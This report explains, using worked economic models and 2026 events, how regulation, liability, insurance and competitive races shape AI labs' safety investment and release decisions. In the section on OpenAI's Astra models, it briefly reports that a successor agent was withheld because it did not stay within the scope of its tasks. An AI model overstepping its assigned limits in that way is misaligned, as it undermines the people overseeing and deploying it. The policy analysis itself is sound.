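# How changes in politics and regulation affect AI developers' spending on safety

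## What a lab decides and how a rule can change the decision

Frontier labs are the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Their models could harm people who neither own the company nor buy from it, so a lab that weighs only its own costs and revenue will tend to spend less on preventing that harm than the public would want. Governments try to narrow this gap with laws, fines and conditions on release, and sometimes with informal pressure.

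Two of a lab's decisions matter most here. The first is its safety investment, which is the compute, staff, money and time it puts into making models less likely to cause harm. The second is its release choice, which is when to release a model, to whom, and with which safeguards.

### Safety investment and release

Part of what a lab invests in safety is compute, the processing capacity of its AI chips, and every use of compute competes for the same chips. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model of a single lab that divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers. The model assumes a starting split of 50, 5 and 45 percent, which does not describe any actual lab. Gan does, however, read one lab's 2026 accounts as putting at least 73 percent of compute spending into uses other than serving paying customers.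 Anthropic, in a filing that Gan quotes, describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool". Extra compute for safety therefore has to come from customers or capability research. Taking it from customers reduces their service but does not delay new models, while taking it from capability research delays the next models.

The safety share, the fraction of a lab's compute or budget that goes to safety, is harder to measure than this suggests. Outsiders cannot easily tell safety research from capability research, as Gan notes, and genuine safety work can also make models more capable. Much safety spending is also not research. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) put the overhead of its new monitoring at roughly 20 percent of the inference compute it covers (inference is the running of a trained model). That percentage applies only to certain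 workloads, not to all of the company's compute, so it is not comparable to Gan's 5 percent. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy, and kept its largest planned run on hold. A safety budget would not necessarily include the cost of the two-week pause.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes the release decision as whether, how and under what conditions to make a system available. OpenAI's decisions about its Astra models covered most of these options in under two months. In early August the company could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities and slowed development, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On September 1 OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model had reached that level, meaning that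 with suitable tools it could find new security holes in many well-defended systems and work out how to attack through them without human direction. At that point OpenAI planned to release the model broadly but limit its most advanced cyber features to a small group of testers, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

OpenAI released the model two days later. It had added monitoring to all external use of the model with tools, at what OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) called "significant compute cost". In late September, the company withheld the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, saying it "didn't quite meet the bar" (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). The new agent had not stayed within the scope of its tasks, according to Kobie (2026), in *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*. Safety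 investment and release decisions are hard to study separately, because the first release involved spending on safeguards and a safety shortfall stopped the next one.

### Who takes part

OpenAI's policy on severe risks, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), gives the go/no-go decision to the chief executive or someone the chief executive names. That person also accepts whatever risk remains and finds the resources for safeguards. An internal Safety Advisory Group first reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, but leadership appoints the group's members and can decide without it. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions, and the board can reverse them. When OpenAI created that committee in May 2024, its members included the chief executive, Sam Altman (Fortune, 2024). OpenAI later announced that the committee would become an independent board committee led by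 Zico Kolter, a machine learning researcher at Carnegie Mellon University. An outside assessment, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), gave OpenAI 75 percent for its go/no-go protocols and zero for a management-level risk committee.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) makes a designated employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, responsible for approving relevant development and deployment decisions and ensuring that the policy has enough resources. That officer and the chief executive propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with a formal role in the company's governance. Since April 2026 the Trust has also had the power to request outside review of the company's risk reports, according to Anthropic (2026). At least 200 employees see those reports unredacted, and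 any employee can report a suspected breach.

Investors have less control over Anthropic than over most companies. Anthropic applied to sell shares to the public in October 2026 (*Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026). In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Mowshowitz interprets the filing to mean that the founders will largely run the company indefinitely through a special class of share, and that they and the employees can together overrule the Trust. Shareholders can still affect the cost of raising money. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' interests against a public mission, and Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might value its stock less because of this.

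Product teams have no named part in these procedures, but they want the same chips and care about the same launch dates. Fortune reported that Jan Leike, who led safety work at OpenAI, left in May 2024 and accused the company of neglecting "safety culture and processes" for "shiny products". He had disagreed with the leadership over priorities for some time. This is one departing employee's view, but it is a reason to doubt that a lab has one set of priorities for a rule to change.

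### Four kinds of political condition

"Political and regulatory conditions" can mean four things, and a lab may react to one of them while ignoring another.

The effect of rules in force, meaning the laws and binding orders that apply today, depends heavily on what brings a lab under them. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, distinguish rules that target models, uses, and companies. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. That same month, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that almost certainly fell below this threshold but beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer rules that cover companies, such as any that spends over $1 billion a year on frontier research and development. They also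 warn against a law that applies only once a model shows dangerous properties, because a lab could stay outside it by not looking for them. Looking for dangerous properties is itself safety investment, so such a law would discourage what it was meant to encourage.

A large fine does little to deter a lab if nobody can detect the violation, and Ball and Ramakrishnan describe the US government as short of both technical expertise and regulatory capacity in this field. An election or a budget can change the chance of enforcement even if the law stays the same.

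A lab often also has to prepare for rules that do not exist yet, because training and safeguards take months. Axios noted that at the start of June 2026, President Trump had still not issued an executive order that could require labs to share new models with the government before release. Labs planning a summer launch had to guess whether they would face this requirement.

Informal pressure covers requests, public criticism, lost contracts, and the fear of an intervention that the lab could not have predicted from published rules. After the US government moved suddenly against Anthropic in June 2026, the cloud analyst David Linthicum told Fortune (2026) that such reactive regulation has a "chilling effect" on research. The magazine suggested that OpenAI, for example, might now hesitate before releasing products, though nobody had yet observed such a response. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s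 S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, however, that Anthropic took political friction seriously enough to list its dispute with the Pentagon among the risks for investors.

A voluntary commitment is a public promise about safety that no law enforces. It is none of the four, and it makes cause and effect harder to identify. OpenAI slowed Astra in August because its own framework required it to, according to Axios, and a White House official said that the company had informed the administration voluntarily. Less than two weeks later OpenAI was rewriting that framework, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). The slowdown is poor evidence that OpenAI was responding to law, though an outsider cannot rule out that expected rules played some part.

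### One lab and one fine

Economists try to separate such influences using comparative statics. They work out what a decision-maker would choose, change one condition while holding the rest fixed, and work out the new choice.

Suppose a lab picks a level of safety s between 0 (none) and 1 (everything it knows how to do). Safety costs ks²/2, where a larger k means that safety is more expensive. Because of the square, each further step costs more than the one before, as it would if the lab made the cheap fixes first. A lab that falls short may have to pay a fine F. The chance of paying is q(1 − s), where q measures how strict enforcement is and 1 − s is the shortfall. The lab's expected cost is

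ks²/2 + q(1 − s)F

A small increase in s adds to the cost of safety at the rate ks and cuts the expected fine at the rate qF. More safety saves money as long as ks is below qF and loses money after that, so the lab stops where the two are equal:

s = qF/k

(If qF is larger than k, the lab goes to the maximum, s = 1.)

Let k = 100, F = 400 and q = 0.1, with money in millions of dollars. The lab's best choice is s = 0.4. It then spends 8 on safety and expects to pay 24 in fines, for a total of 32, compared with 40 if it did nothing and 50 if it chose maximum safety. If q doubles to 0.2, the best choice rises to s = 0.8, with 32 spent on safety and 16 expected in fines. Safety spending quadruples while the safety level only doubles, so a researcher who measures budgets would report a much larger response to the reform than one who measures safeguards. Once q reaches 0.25, the lab chooses maximum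 safety, and stricter enforcement has no further effect on its choice.

Each kind of political condition has its place in the formula:

| Condition | Best s |
|---|---|
| Starting case: k = 100, F = 400, q = 0.1 | 0.4 |
| The legislature doubles the fine | 0.8 |
| The regulator doubles enforcement | 0.8 |
| No law yet, and the lab sees a 50% chance that the starting case will apply | 0.2 |
| Starting case, plus informal pressure that costs the lab 20(1 − s) | 0.6 |
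| Starting case, but officials punish caution at a cost of 20s | 0.2 |
| A subsidy halves k | 0.8 |
| Starting case, plus a legal minimum of 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Starting case, plus a legal minimum of 0.6 | 0.6 |

The fine and the strictness of enforcement are interchangeable here because only their product matters, unless the fine is more than the company could pay. Two very different political situations also lead to s = 0.2, so the level of safety alone is not enough to identify its cause. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) presents a fuller model of an AI provider and the firms that build on its AI. It includes the same policy tools: a safety penalty, investment costs that a subsidy can lower, and an audited minimum. There too, the minimum matters only when it exceeds what the provider would have chosen without it.

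A stricter rule can abruptly change a lab's decision to release a model, and its timing can determine whether the lab drops the model or makes it safer. Suppose the model would earn 45, and the lab risks the fine only if it releases. In the starting case the total cost is 32, so the lab releases the model. Now suppose q doubles. A lab that has not yet spent anything faces a total cost of at least 48 and drops the model. A lab that has already spent 8 on safety would face an expected fine of 48 if it released immediately, which is more than the model would earn. But if it spent another 24 on safety, s would rise to 0.8 and the expected fine would fall to 16. Its remaining cost would then be 40, which is less than 45, so it adds the safeguards and releases the model later.

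### When other labs can move

A lab's best response is the choice that serves it best, given what the other labs are doing. In a Nash equilibrium, every lab is making its best response, so none gains by changing only its own choice. Two labs that both release early can be in equilibrium even though each would prefer that both wait, because neither gains by waiting alone. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* finds a similar collective-action problem, in the form of a gap between equilibrium investment and the level that would be best for the industry.

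Choices are strategic complements if one player doing more makes the others want to do more, and strategic substitutes if it makes them want to do less. The labs' own policies suggest that safeguards are closer to complements. OpenAI may lower its required safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable protection, provided that OpenAI says so publicly, does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and stays more protective than the rival. Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match a competitor's better safeguard where the cost is similar. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* describes a case of substitutes, in which the firms that build on a model need to invest less in safety as the model's provider invests more.

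### What the example takes for granted

The formula s = qF/k depends on four assumptions. Experiments, data from other industries and the labs' conduct in 2025 and 2026 all test these assumptions.

- There is one decision-maker. An actual lab has a chief executive, a board, safety staff and others who may disagree, and its procedure for settling the disagreement can change the answer.
- The ranking of outcomes is fixed. A lab that plans for s = 0.8 still wants 0.8 when the launch date comes, and would want it however the law described the penalty.
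- The lab knows the rule, including F and q. In June 2026 labs did not know whether there would be a rule at all.
- There are no rivals. Nobody else releases first, takes the customers, or changes its own safeguards in reply.

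## How one developer and its customers respond to fines, liability and standards

In the one-lab example, a larger fine led the lab to spend more on safety. This works only while the lab can pay the fine. Liability, the duty to compensate people for harm, can quickly reach the limit of what the lab can pay, because damages grow with the harm regardless of what the lab can afford.

### Harm larger than the lab's assets

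Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, calls a party judgment proof if it cannot pay in full the amount for which a court finds it liable, and points out that this can happen to firms as well as to individuals. To see the effect on safety, replace the fine in the example with damages. Suppose a model without safeguards has a 10 percent chance of causing harm worth 800 (in millions of dollars, as before), and a safety level of s cuts that chance to 0.1(1 − s). Safety still costs 50s². Under strict liability a lab pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was, so a lab with enough money faces an expected cost of

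50s² + 80(1 − s)

and does best at s = 0.8. At that level safety spending and expected harm also add up to the least, so the lab's interest and the public's coincide.

A lab with assets W below 800 can lose only W, so its expected payment is 0.1(1 − s)W. Its best choice drops to s = W/1000.

| Lab's assets | Best s under strict liability | Expected harm | Part that victims bear themselves | Best s under negligence |
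|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 or more | 0.8 | 16 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 600 | 0.6 | 32 | 8 | 0.8 |
| 400 | 0.4 | 48 | 24 | 0.4 or 0.8 |
| 200 | 0.2 | 64 | 48 | 0.2 |

Higher damages would not change the results in the lower rows. If courts doubled the award to 1,600, a lab with only 400 would still lose 400. A regulator can do better by inspecting before anything goes wrong. If the same lab faces a 0.2(1 − s) chance of being fined 400 for a shortfall, it chooses s = 0.8, although the fine is only half the harm.

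The last column shows a different liability rule, negligence, under which a lab pays only if its safety was below the level the court considers adequate, here 0.8. Meeting that level costs 32 and removes all liability. Falling short would cost a lab with 600 at least 42, so it complies. At 400 the two options cost the same, and below that the lab ignores the standard. Negligence therefore keeps safety high for some labs that could not pay for the whole harm, but it requires a court to know what adequate safety is. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) describes standards in the frontier AI industry as still very much in flux.

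Limited assets can also lead a lab to release a model it would otherwise drop. Suppose again that the model would earn 45. A lab that could pay for all the harm would face a total cost of 48 and drop the model. A lab with 400 in assets faces a cost of 32, so it releases the model and expects a profit of 13, while victims face expected losses of 24 that nobody will repay.

A small effect works in the other direction. Victims cannot collect money that a lab has already spent on safety, which makes safety a little cheaper for a lab that would lose everything after an accident. In the example, this raises s from 0.40 to about 0.42 for the lab with 400. The effect shrinks as the harm becomes less likely, as Trout notes, so it helps little against rare catastrophes.

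### When compulsory insurance helps

A judgment-proof lab has no reason to insure itself against losses it would never pay, so insurance would have to be compulsory to change its behaviour. In *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, Shavell (2005) finds that compulsory insurance tends to improve incentives to take care when insurers can observe how careful the insured party is, and weakens them when insurers cannot.

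Suppose the law requires cover for the full 800. An insurer that can see s charges a premium equal to the expected payout, 80(1 − s). The lab then faces the same costs as a lab that could pay the full 800 itself, and it chooses s = 0.8. An insurer that cannot see s must charge the same premium whatever s the lab chooses. Safety then saves the lab no money, so if it releases at all it chooses s = 0, and the insurer, expecting this, charges 80. With such an insurer, compulsory insurance would lower s from 0.4 to 0 for the lab with 400.

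Most real insurers would be somewhere in between. If the premium falls by only a fraction v of each reduction in risk, the lab chooses s = 0.8v, which is better than the uninsured 0.4 only if v is above one half. More generally, v has to exceed the lab's assets divided by the harm, so an insurer can improve on no insurance with a rough estimate of a poor lab's risk but needs a much more accurate one for a rich lab. A deductible, the part of a claim that the lab pays first, limits how far insurance can lower s. With a deductible of 400, the lab stays at 0.4 even if the insurer can't observe its risk at all.

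Gan observes that outsiders cannot easily tell safety research from capability research, so an insurer would probably need its own inspectors. Trout cites American Nuclear Insurers as a precedent. It employs nuclear engineers, inspects power plants and sets premiums partly by the results.

Shavell's alternative is to let only parties with enough assets engage in the risky activity. Shavell (2005) writes that parties unable to pay for the harm they cause tend to engage in it too often, and an asset requirement reduces this tendency. The requirement can also exclude parties whose activity would have been worthwhile.

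How many frontier labs are judgment proof depends on the size of the disaster. Trout uses a claim of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. On mid-2025 figures, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could have paid it, many of the startups plausibly could not, and OpenAI and Anthropic could have paid only if investors put in more money. Those figures are out of date, and OpenAI and Anthropic have grown a great deal since, but growth also makes $20 billion of insurance matter less. If the example were in billions of dollars, a lab with $400 billion in assets that added $20 billion of well-priced cover would raise s only from 0.40 to 0.42, still far below 0.8.

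Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, concludes that inability to pay is not the main reason labs neglect catastrophic risks, and doubts that the heads of OpenAI or xAI would act very differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion in cash. The argument for insurance therefore depends mostly on its other benefits. An insurer can fund safety research that no lab wants to fund alone because its rivals would also benefit, and it can make optimistic founders consider rare disasters. Trout would require labs to insure against catastrophes only, preferably through one specialised insurer that they own jointly, and would not let a lab meet the requirement with an insurer of its own.

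This might not reduce harm, because an insurer profits from smaller payouts and can shrink them without preventing accidents. Trout cites research on cyber insurance in which insurers hired lawyers who suppressed damaging information. Insurers have priced known dangers fairly well but failed to foresee the terrorist losses of 2001 or the business closures of the pandemic. AI labs may pose both known and unforeseen dangers.

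### A weak standard for the specialist alone

A minimum standard applies before any harm occurs, and lawmakers have to decide who must meet it. Many companies take a general-purpose model and adapt it to one use, such as medical screening. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, study a general-purpose developer and one such specialist, with this order of moves:

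1. The regulator announces a minimum level of safety for the developer, the specialist or both.
2. The two companies agree how to split the revenue.
3. The developer builds the model and brings it to safety level g.
4. The specialist adapts the model and raises safety from g to a final level s.

Buyers pay more for a safer product, so revenue rises with s. Either company can walk away, and then both earn nothing. In the simplest version revenue equals s, the developer's work costs g² and the specialist's work costs (s − g)². With an even split, the profits are

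developer: s/2 − g²

specialist: s/2 − (s − g)²

(Safety has no upper limit of 1 here, unlike in the one-lab example.)

The specialist adds 0.25 to whatever level it receives, because going further would cost more than its half of the extra revenue. The developer makes the same calculation for its own work and also stops at 0.25. The product ends up at s = 0.5, and each company earns 0.1875.

Now suppose the regulator requires the specialist's product to reach a safety level of 0.4. The product is already at 0.5, but the rule lowers its final safety to 0.4. Without the rule, if the developer did no safety work, the specialist would add its usual step and stop at 0.25. With the rule, the specialist has to continue to 0.4. The developer can therefore spend nothing on safety and earn 0.2, which is more than the 0.1875 it earned before. The specialist spends 0.16 on safety and keeps 0.04, which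 is still better than walking away.

The formulas in the paper give these results for other minimums, if the split stays even:

| Minimum standard | Developer's g | Final s | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.3 for the specialist | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.4 for the specialist | 0 | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 0.6 for the specialist | 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0 |
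| 1.0 for the specialist | 0.29 | 1.0 | 0.41 | 0 |
| 0.5 for the developer, 1.0 for the specialist | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The rule backfires for minimums between 0.375 and 0.5. Laufer and colleagues prove that, with costs of this form, such a range exists just below the unregulated level whenever both companies get a share of the revenue. The range is narrower when the developer's share is small. If the developer gets a fifth of the revenue, the range is only 0.45 to 0.5. The loss of safety can also be slight. In the paper's worked example, where the companies choose the revenue split that maximises their joint profit, a minimum of 0.49 lowers safety from 0.5 to 0.49.

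A minimum at or above the level the market already reaches cannot lower safety, but it can hurt the specialist. In the table, a minimum of 0.6 or 1.0 on the specialist alone raises safety, but the developer does just enough to keep the specialist from withdrawing and takes all the profit. A developer in this position would rather lawmakers regulated uses than models.

### Why both companies can gain from a standard

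In the last row of the table, safety doubles and both companies earn more than they did without any rule. They could not have reached this result by agreement alone. If the developer raised safety to 0.5 because the specialist promised to raise it to 1.0, the specialist would earn 0.25 by keeping the promise but 0.3125 by stopping at 0.75. Stopping there would leave the developer with 0.125, less than the 0.1875 it started with. A developer that foresees this does not go to 0.5 without the standard, which makes the promise enforceable.

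The same holds for small changes from any starting point in the model. If each company raises its own contribution by a small amount e, final safety rises by 2e. Each company had already stopped where its own extra work just paid for itself, so its own e costs about as much as it brings in. Each also gains revenue from the other's e at no cost to itself, so both gain if e is small. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this could explain why some companies call for regulation of their own industry.

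These results also hold when the companies choose how well the product performs as well as how safe it is. In almost 50,000 simulated games, the minimum again backfired when it was just below the unregulated level and applied mainly to the specialist. When it applied only to the specialist, the developer put its effort into performance and left safety to the specialist.

The finding that a weak rule can backfire depends on buyers being willing to pay for safety. If safety brings in no revenue because the people at risk are not party to the sale, companies provide little of it even without a rule, so a weak rule cannot reduce it much. The finding therefore applies better to the reliability of a medical product than to the risk that someone uses a model to build a weapon.

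### A supply chain in which weak rules do not backfire

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* reaches a different conclusion about rules for specialists. In its model, one developer serves m competing specialists. The developer first chooses its amount of safety training data, n. The specialists then bargain with it over fees, add their own safety data, k, and compete for buyers. Because the developer's data fits each specialist's task imperfectly, it counts as only n^ρ, with ρ between 0 and 1. The total safety data behind a product is therefore T = k + n^ρ. Accidents add b/T^β to the cost of each unit sold, and a higher β means accident costs fall faster as data accumulates.

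Each specialist adds data until the last item costs as much as it saves:

k = max(0, K − n^ρ), where K = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β))

Here λ is the specialist's cost per item of data, and A measures how strongly its profit depends on its unit cost. K is a target, and if the developer contributes less than K, the specialists make up the difference.

The developer gains from safety through its fees, because specialists with lower costs can pay more. With subscription fees its choice is

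n = max(1, min(n₁, n₂))

n₁ = (mφρλ/λₚ)^(1/(1−ρ))

n₂ = (mφρβbA/λₚ)^(1/(1+ρβ))

where φ is the developer's bargaining power and λₚ its cost per item of data. (The minimum of 1 stands for the safety of the model before extra training.) The formula for n₁ applies while the specialists still add data, so that the developer's work saves them spending. The formula for n₂ applies once they add none, and the developer's work directly reduces accidents. Both rise with m, because one improvement to the model serves every specialist.

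In an example with ten specialists, ρ = φ = 0.5, β = 1, bA = 100 and both data costs equal to 1, the target is K = 10. The developer chooses n = 6.25, which counts as 2.5 toward the target, and each specialist adds the remaining 7.5. A legal minimum of 8 for the specialists changes nothing, because they are already at 10. A minimum of 12 makes each specialist add 9.5, and the developer's contribution stays at 2.5.

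With fifty specialists and the other numbers unchanged, the developer does all the safety work, and its data counts as about 10.8. A minimum of 12 for the specialists now raises the developer's contribution to 12, because closing the gap once costs less than having fifty specialists each close it. The developer recovers part of the saving through its fees. In this model, a rule for specialists never lowers the developer's investment, and raises it only in cases like this one, where the specialists had left safety to the developer.

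### Audits, fines and subsidies

The same paper compares several policies. Applied to the case with ten specialists, its formulas give:

| Policy | Developer's contribution | Each specialist adds | Total safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 | 7.5 | 10 |
| Audited minimum of 12 for specialists | 2.5 | 9.5 | 12 |
| Audit that makes the developer contribute 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Fines that double the cost of accidents | 2.5 | 11.6 | 14.1 |
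| Subsidy that halves the specialists' data costs | 1.25 | 12.9 | 14.1 |
| Subsidy that halves the developer's data costs | 5 | 5 | 10 |

Policies aimed at the developer leave total safety at 10 here, because the specialists cut back by as much as the developer adds. These policies can still lower total spending. When an audit doubles the developer's contribution, the developer spends 18.75 more, while the ten specialists together spend 25 less. A researcher who looked at only the developer's spending or only the specialists' would therefore misjudge the audit's effect on safety. With fifty specialists, halving the developer's data costs raises total safety from about 10.8 to 13.6, because the specialists contribute nothing to begin with and so cannot cut back.

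Audits and fines reduce the companies' profits, and strict ones may slow the adoption of AI or drive the developer out of the market. Subsidies raise both safety and profits, but the government has to fund them. The comparison assumes that minimum standards are perfectly enforced and covers everyday failures such as toxic output or bad advice. The paper explicitly excludes catastrophic risk, where a company is most likely to lack the assets to cover the harm.

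If lawmakers move part of the existing liability for accidents from the specialists to the developer, safety does not change, because the developer passes the cost on in its fees. Adding new liability encourages safety by making accidents more expensive, but also discourages it by leaving both sides with less profit to protect. The first effect is stronger when safety work can prevent most of the accidents. The finding that moving liability leaves safety unchanged presumably also depends on everyone being able to pay. If the specialist is a small company that a large claim would bankrupt, moving liability to a richer developer puts more money at risk and should increase safety.

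### Which model applies

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* attributes the disagreement to the earlier model's simplified costs and lack of explicit competition and bargaining. The order of bargaining and investment is enough to explain it. In the model by Laufer and colleagues, the companies agree on their shares of revenue before the developer invests. If the developer leaves the safety work to the specialist, it still collects half the revenue and bears none of the specialist's extra cost. In the later model, the companies bargain after the developer has invested and divide what is left after the specialist's costs, so leaving work to the specialist lowers the developer's fee.

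We can check this by keeping the costs from the earlier model but having the companies bargain last, over revenue minus the specialist's costs. A minimum standard below the current level can only reduce the amount they divide, and it leaves the developer's current choice as profitable as before. The developer therefore has no reason to switch to an option it had already rejected, so the rule does not backfire.

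The effect of a minimum also depends on how the specialist reacts. In the earlier model, the specialist adds a fixed amount to whatever it receives. In the later one, it aims for a fixed total, so a minimum below that total has no effect as long as the specialist is adding something of its own.

Three kinds of evidence would help to tell which model fits a particular market:

- **Contracts.** A revenue share that the companies fix before development points towards backfiring. Fees that they negotiate once the model exists, and that fall when the customer has to do more safety work, point the other way.
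- **Customers' reactions to a safer model.** If a new version arrives with better safeguards and customers cut their own safety work by the same amount, they are aiming for a total. If they carry on as before, they are adding a fixed step.
- **Safety before and after a weak rule.** Backfiring would leave products that used to exceed the minimum sitting exactly on it, with less safety work by the developer and higher profits for it. The later model predicts no change in those products.

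The last test is the most direct, but it requires safety measurements from before the rule. A regulator that starts collecting data only when the rule takes effect would find every product in compliance and could not tell whether safety had fallen.

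## What changes when rivals respond

The developers in the supply-chain models had customers but no direct competitors, whereas a frontier lab that spends an extra month on safety may see a rival release first. Economists study this problem with race models, in which several labs each decide how much safety to give up for speed. In the simplest models, each lab chooses only once, but in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms can change their speed at any time.

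### A leader and a follower

Much of this work starts from the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016). Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

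A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team does not care which team wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses s, the follower can win only by cutting its own safety to just under s − Δ, and winning is then worth about s − Δ to it. Staying behind is worth (1 − e)s. Overtaking therefore pays only if

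s − Δ > (1 − e)s, or s > Δ/e

The leader would like to be safe, because a disaster would cost it the prize. It raises its safety until the follower is about to overtake:

s = Δ/e (or s = 1 if the lead is larger than e)

Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60 percent. The follower could win with a safety level just under 0.2, but winning that way is worth no more to it than staying behind, which is worth 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. If enmity falls to 0.25, the leader can raise its safety level to 0.8 and still stay ahead.

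0.4 is the highest of several possible equilibria. The teams could also settle at 0.3 for the leader and 0.1 for the follower, with the follower close enough behind to stop the leader from slowing down. But the follower gains nothing from running this risk, so 0.4 is the more natural prediction.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) examines one way to lower enmity. Under a windfall clause, labs promise to donate part of any enormous profits from AI to good causes. Losing then matters less because the winner keeps less. If the labs value the donations as highly as their own profits, a promise to donate half would cut enmity from 0.5 to 0.25 and raise safety from 0.4 to 0.8. If they value a donated dollar at only 60 cents, safety would rise to 0.64.

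In this model, labs are better off signing in a wide range of cases, especially when the race is dangerous, as long as the clause takes effect only once everyone has signed. The winner would still have to keep its promise, and Bova and colleagues note that by then it might be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings.

### A minimum for both, or a promise by one

Armstrong and colleagues do not consider a legal minimum, but its effect follows from their assumptions. In the earlier example, with a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4. A minimum of 0.3 for both teams would let the leader choose more safety, even though the leader already exceeds it. The follower could no longer go below 0.3, so the leader could move up to 0.5 and still finish first. The minimum starts to help once it exceeds 0.2, because the follower would have to drop to that level to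 threaten the leader.

When rivals respond, a minimum safety standard set below the current level raises safety, because it restrains the rival whose threat was keeping the leader from being safer. In the earlier models, such a minimum had no effect or even backfired.

If the leader alone commits to a safety level of 0.5, the follower overtakes it with a level just under 0.3, and the first powerful AI is less safe than it would have been without the promise. The leader would have to commit to more than 0.6 to make the outcome safer, and it would still lose the race.

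### What the teams know about each other

Governments can also require labs to disclose what their systems can do. To study information, Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum μ. A larger μ means that skill matters more for winning and cutting corners matters less. With μ = 0.5 and enmity of 0.5, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

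| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No team's capability, not even its own | 50% | 80% |
| Only its own capability | 78% | 86% |
| Every team's capability | 67% | 83% |

Teams are safest when they don't know anyone's capability, including their own, because a team that knows its position may find a reason to take risks. A team that knows only its own capability cuts safety when that capability is low. If everyone's capability is public, the leader cuts safety when the second team is close behind.

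Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that real teams were close to the first row, since nobody knew how hard powerful AI would be to build. Labs that can test each other's released models are probably closer to the last row. When labs already know their own capabilities, disclosure by all of them lowers the risk in this example, but not always. With two teams and μ = 3, the risk doubles from 8 to 16 percent when private information becomes public. A disclosure rule could therefore lower or raise the risk, depending on how much a lab can gain by skimping on safety.

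### More firms and more resources

In the table above, five teams are more dangerous than two, whatever the teams know, but with private information and a high μ, the effect of extra teams can reverse. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a similar result with a different model. In it, firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of arriving first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe. When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, and AGI is more dangerous when it arrives.

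When the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they race even though each expects AGI to do it more harm than good. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* quotes Dziuda's explanation: "Because other firms are racing." Suppose AGI has an 80 percent chance of bringing the winner 10 and a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in which every firm loses 100. The winner's expected payoff is 8 − 20 = −12, so it would prefer that nobody built AGI. But if a firm drops out while another goes ahead, its expected payoff is −20, so each firm stays in the race.

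More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on safety depends on the same critical number of firms. When there are few firms, extra resources can also make AGI safer, because each firm can spend more on both speed and safety. Above the critical number, they make it more dangerous. A limit on computing power could therefore reduce safety in an industry with few firms and improve it in one with many.

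Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if one firm can credibly commit to a slower and safer approach, its rivals slow down too, and everyone can end up better off. This result is more optimistic than the leader-and-follower example, probably because speed in their model improves a firm's chances of winning but doesn't guarantee it. In the earlier example, a small concession by the leader is enough for the follower to win the race.

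A government project that put safety first could also make private firms more cautious, though the benefit depends on market conditions. Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago News that firms may support industry-wide rules because such rules ease the pressure to sacrifice safety.

Competition can encourage investment in safety. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, competition generally leads the specialists to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, because a specialist with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take sales from its rivals. That model covers everyday failures, which hurt the company whose product causes them, whereas the race models cover disasters that strike every firm. In the race models, investing in safety lowers a firm's chance of winning.

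### Cheaper compute

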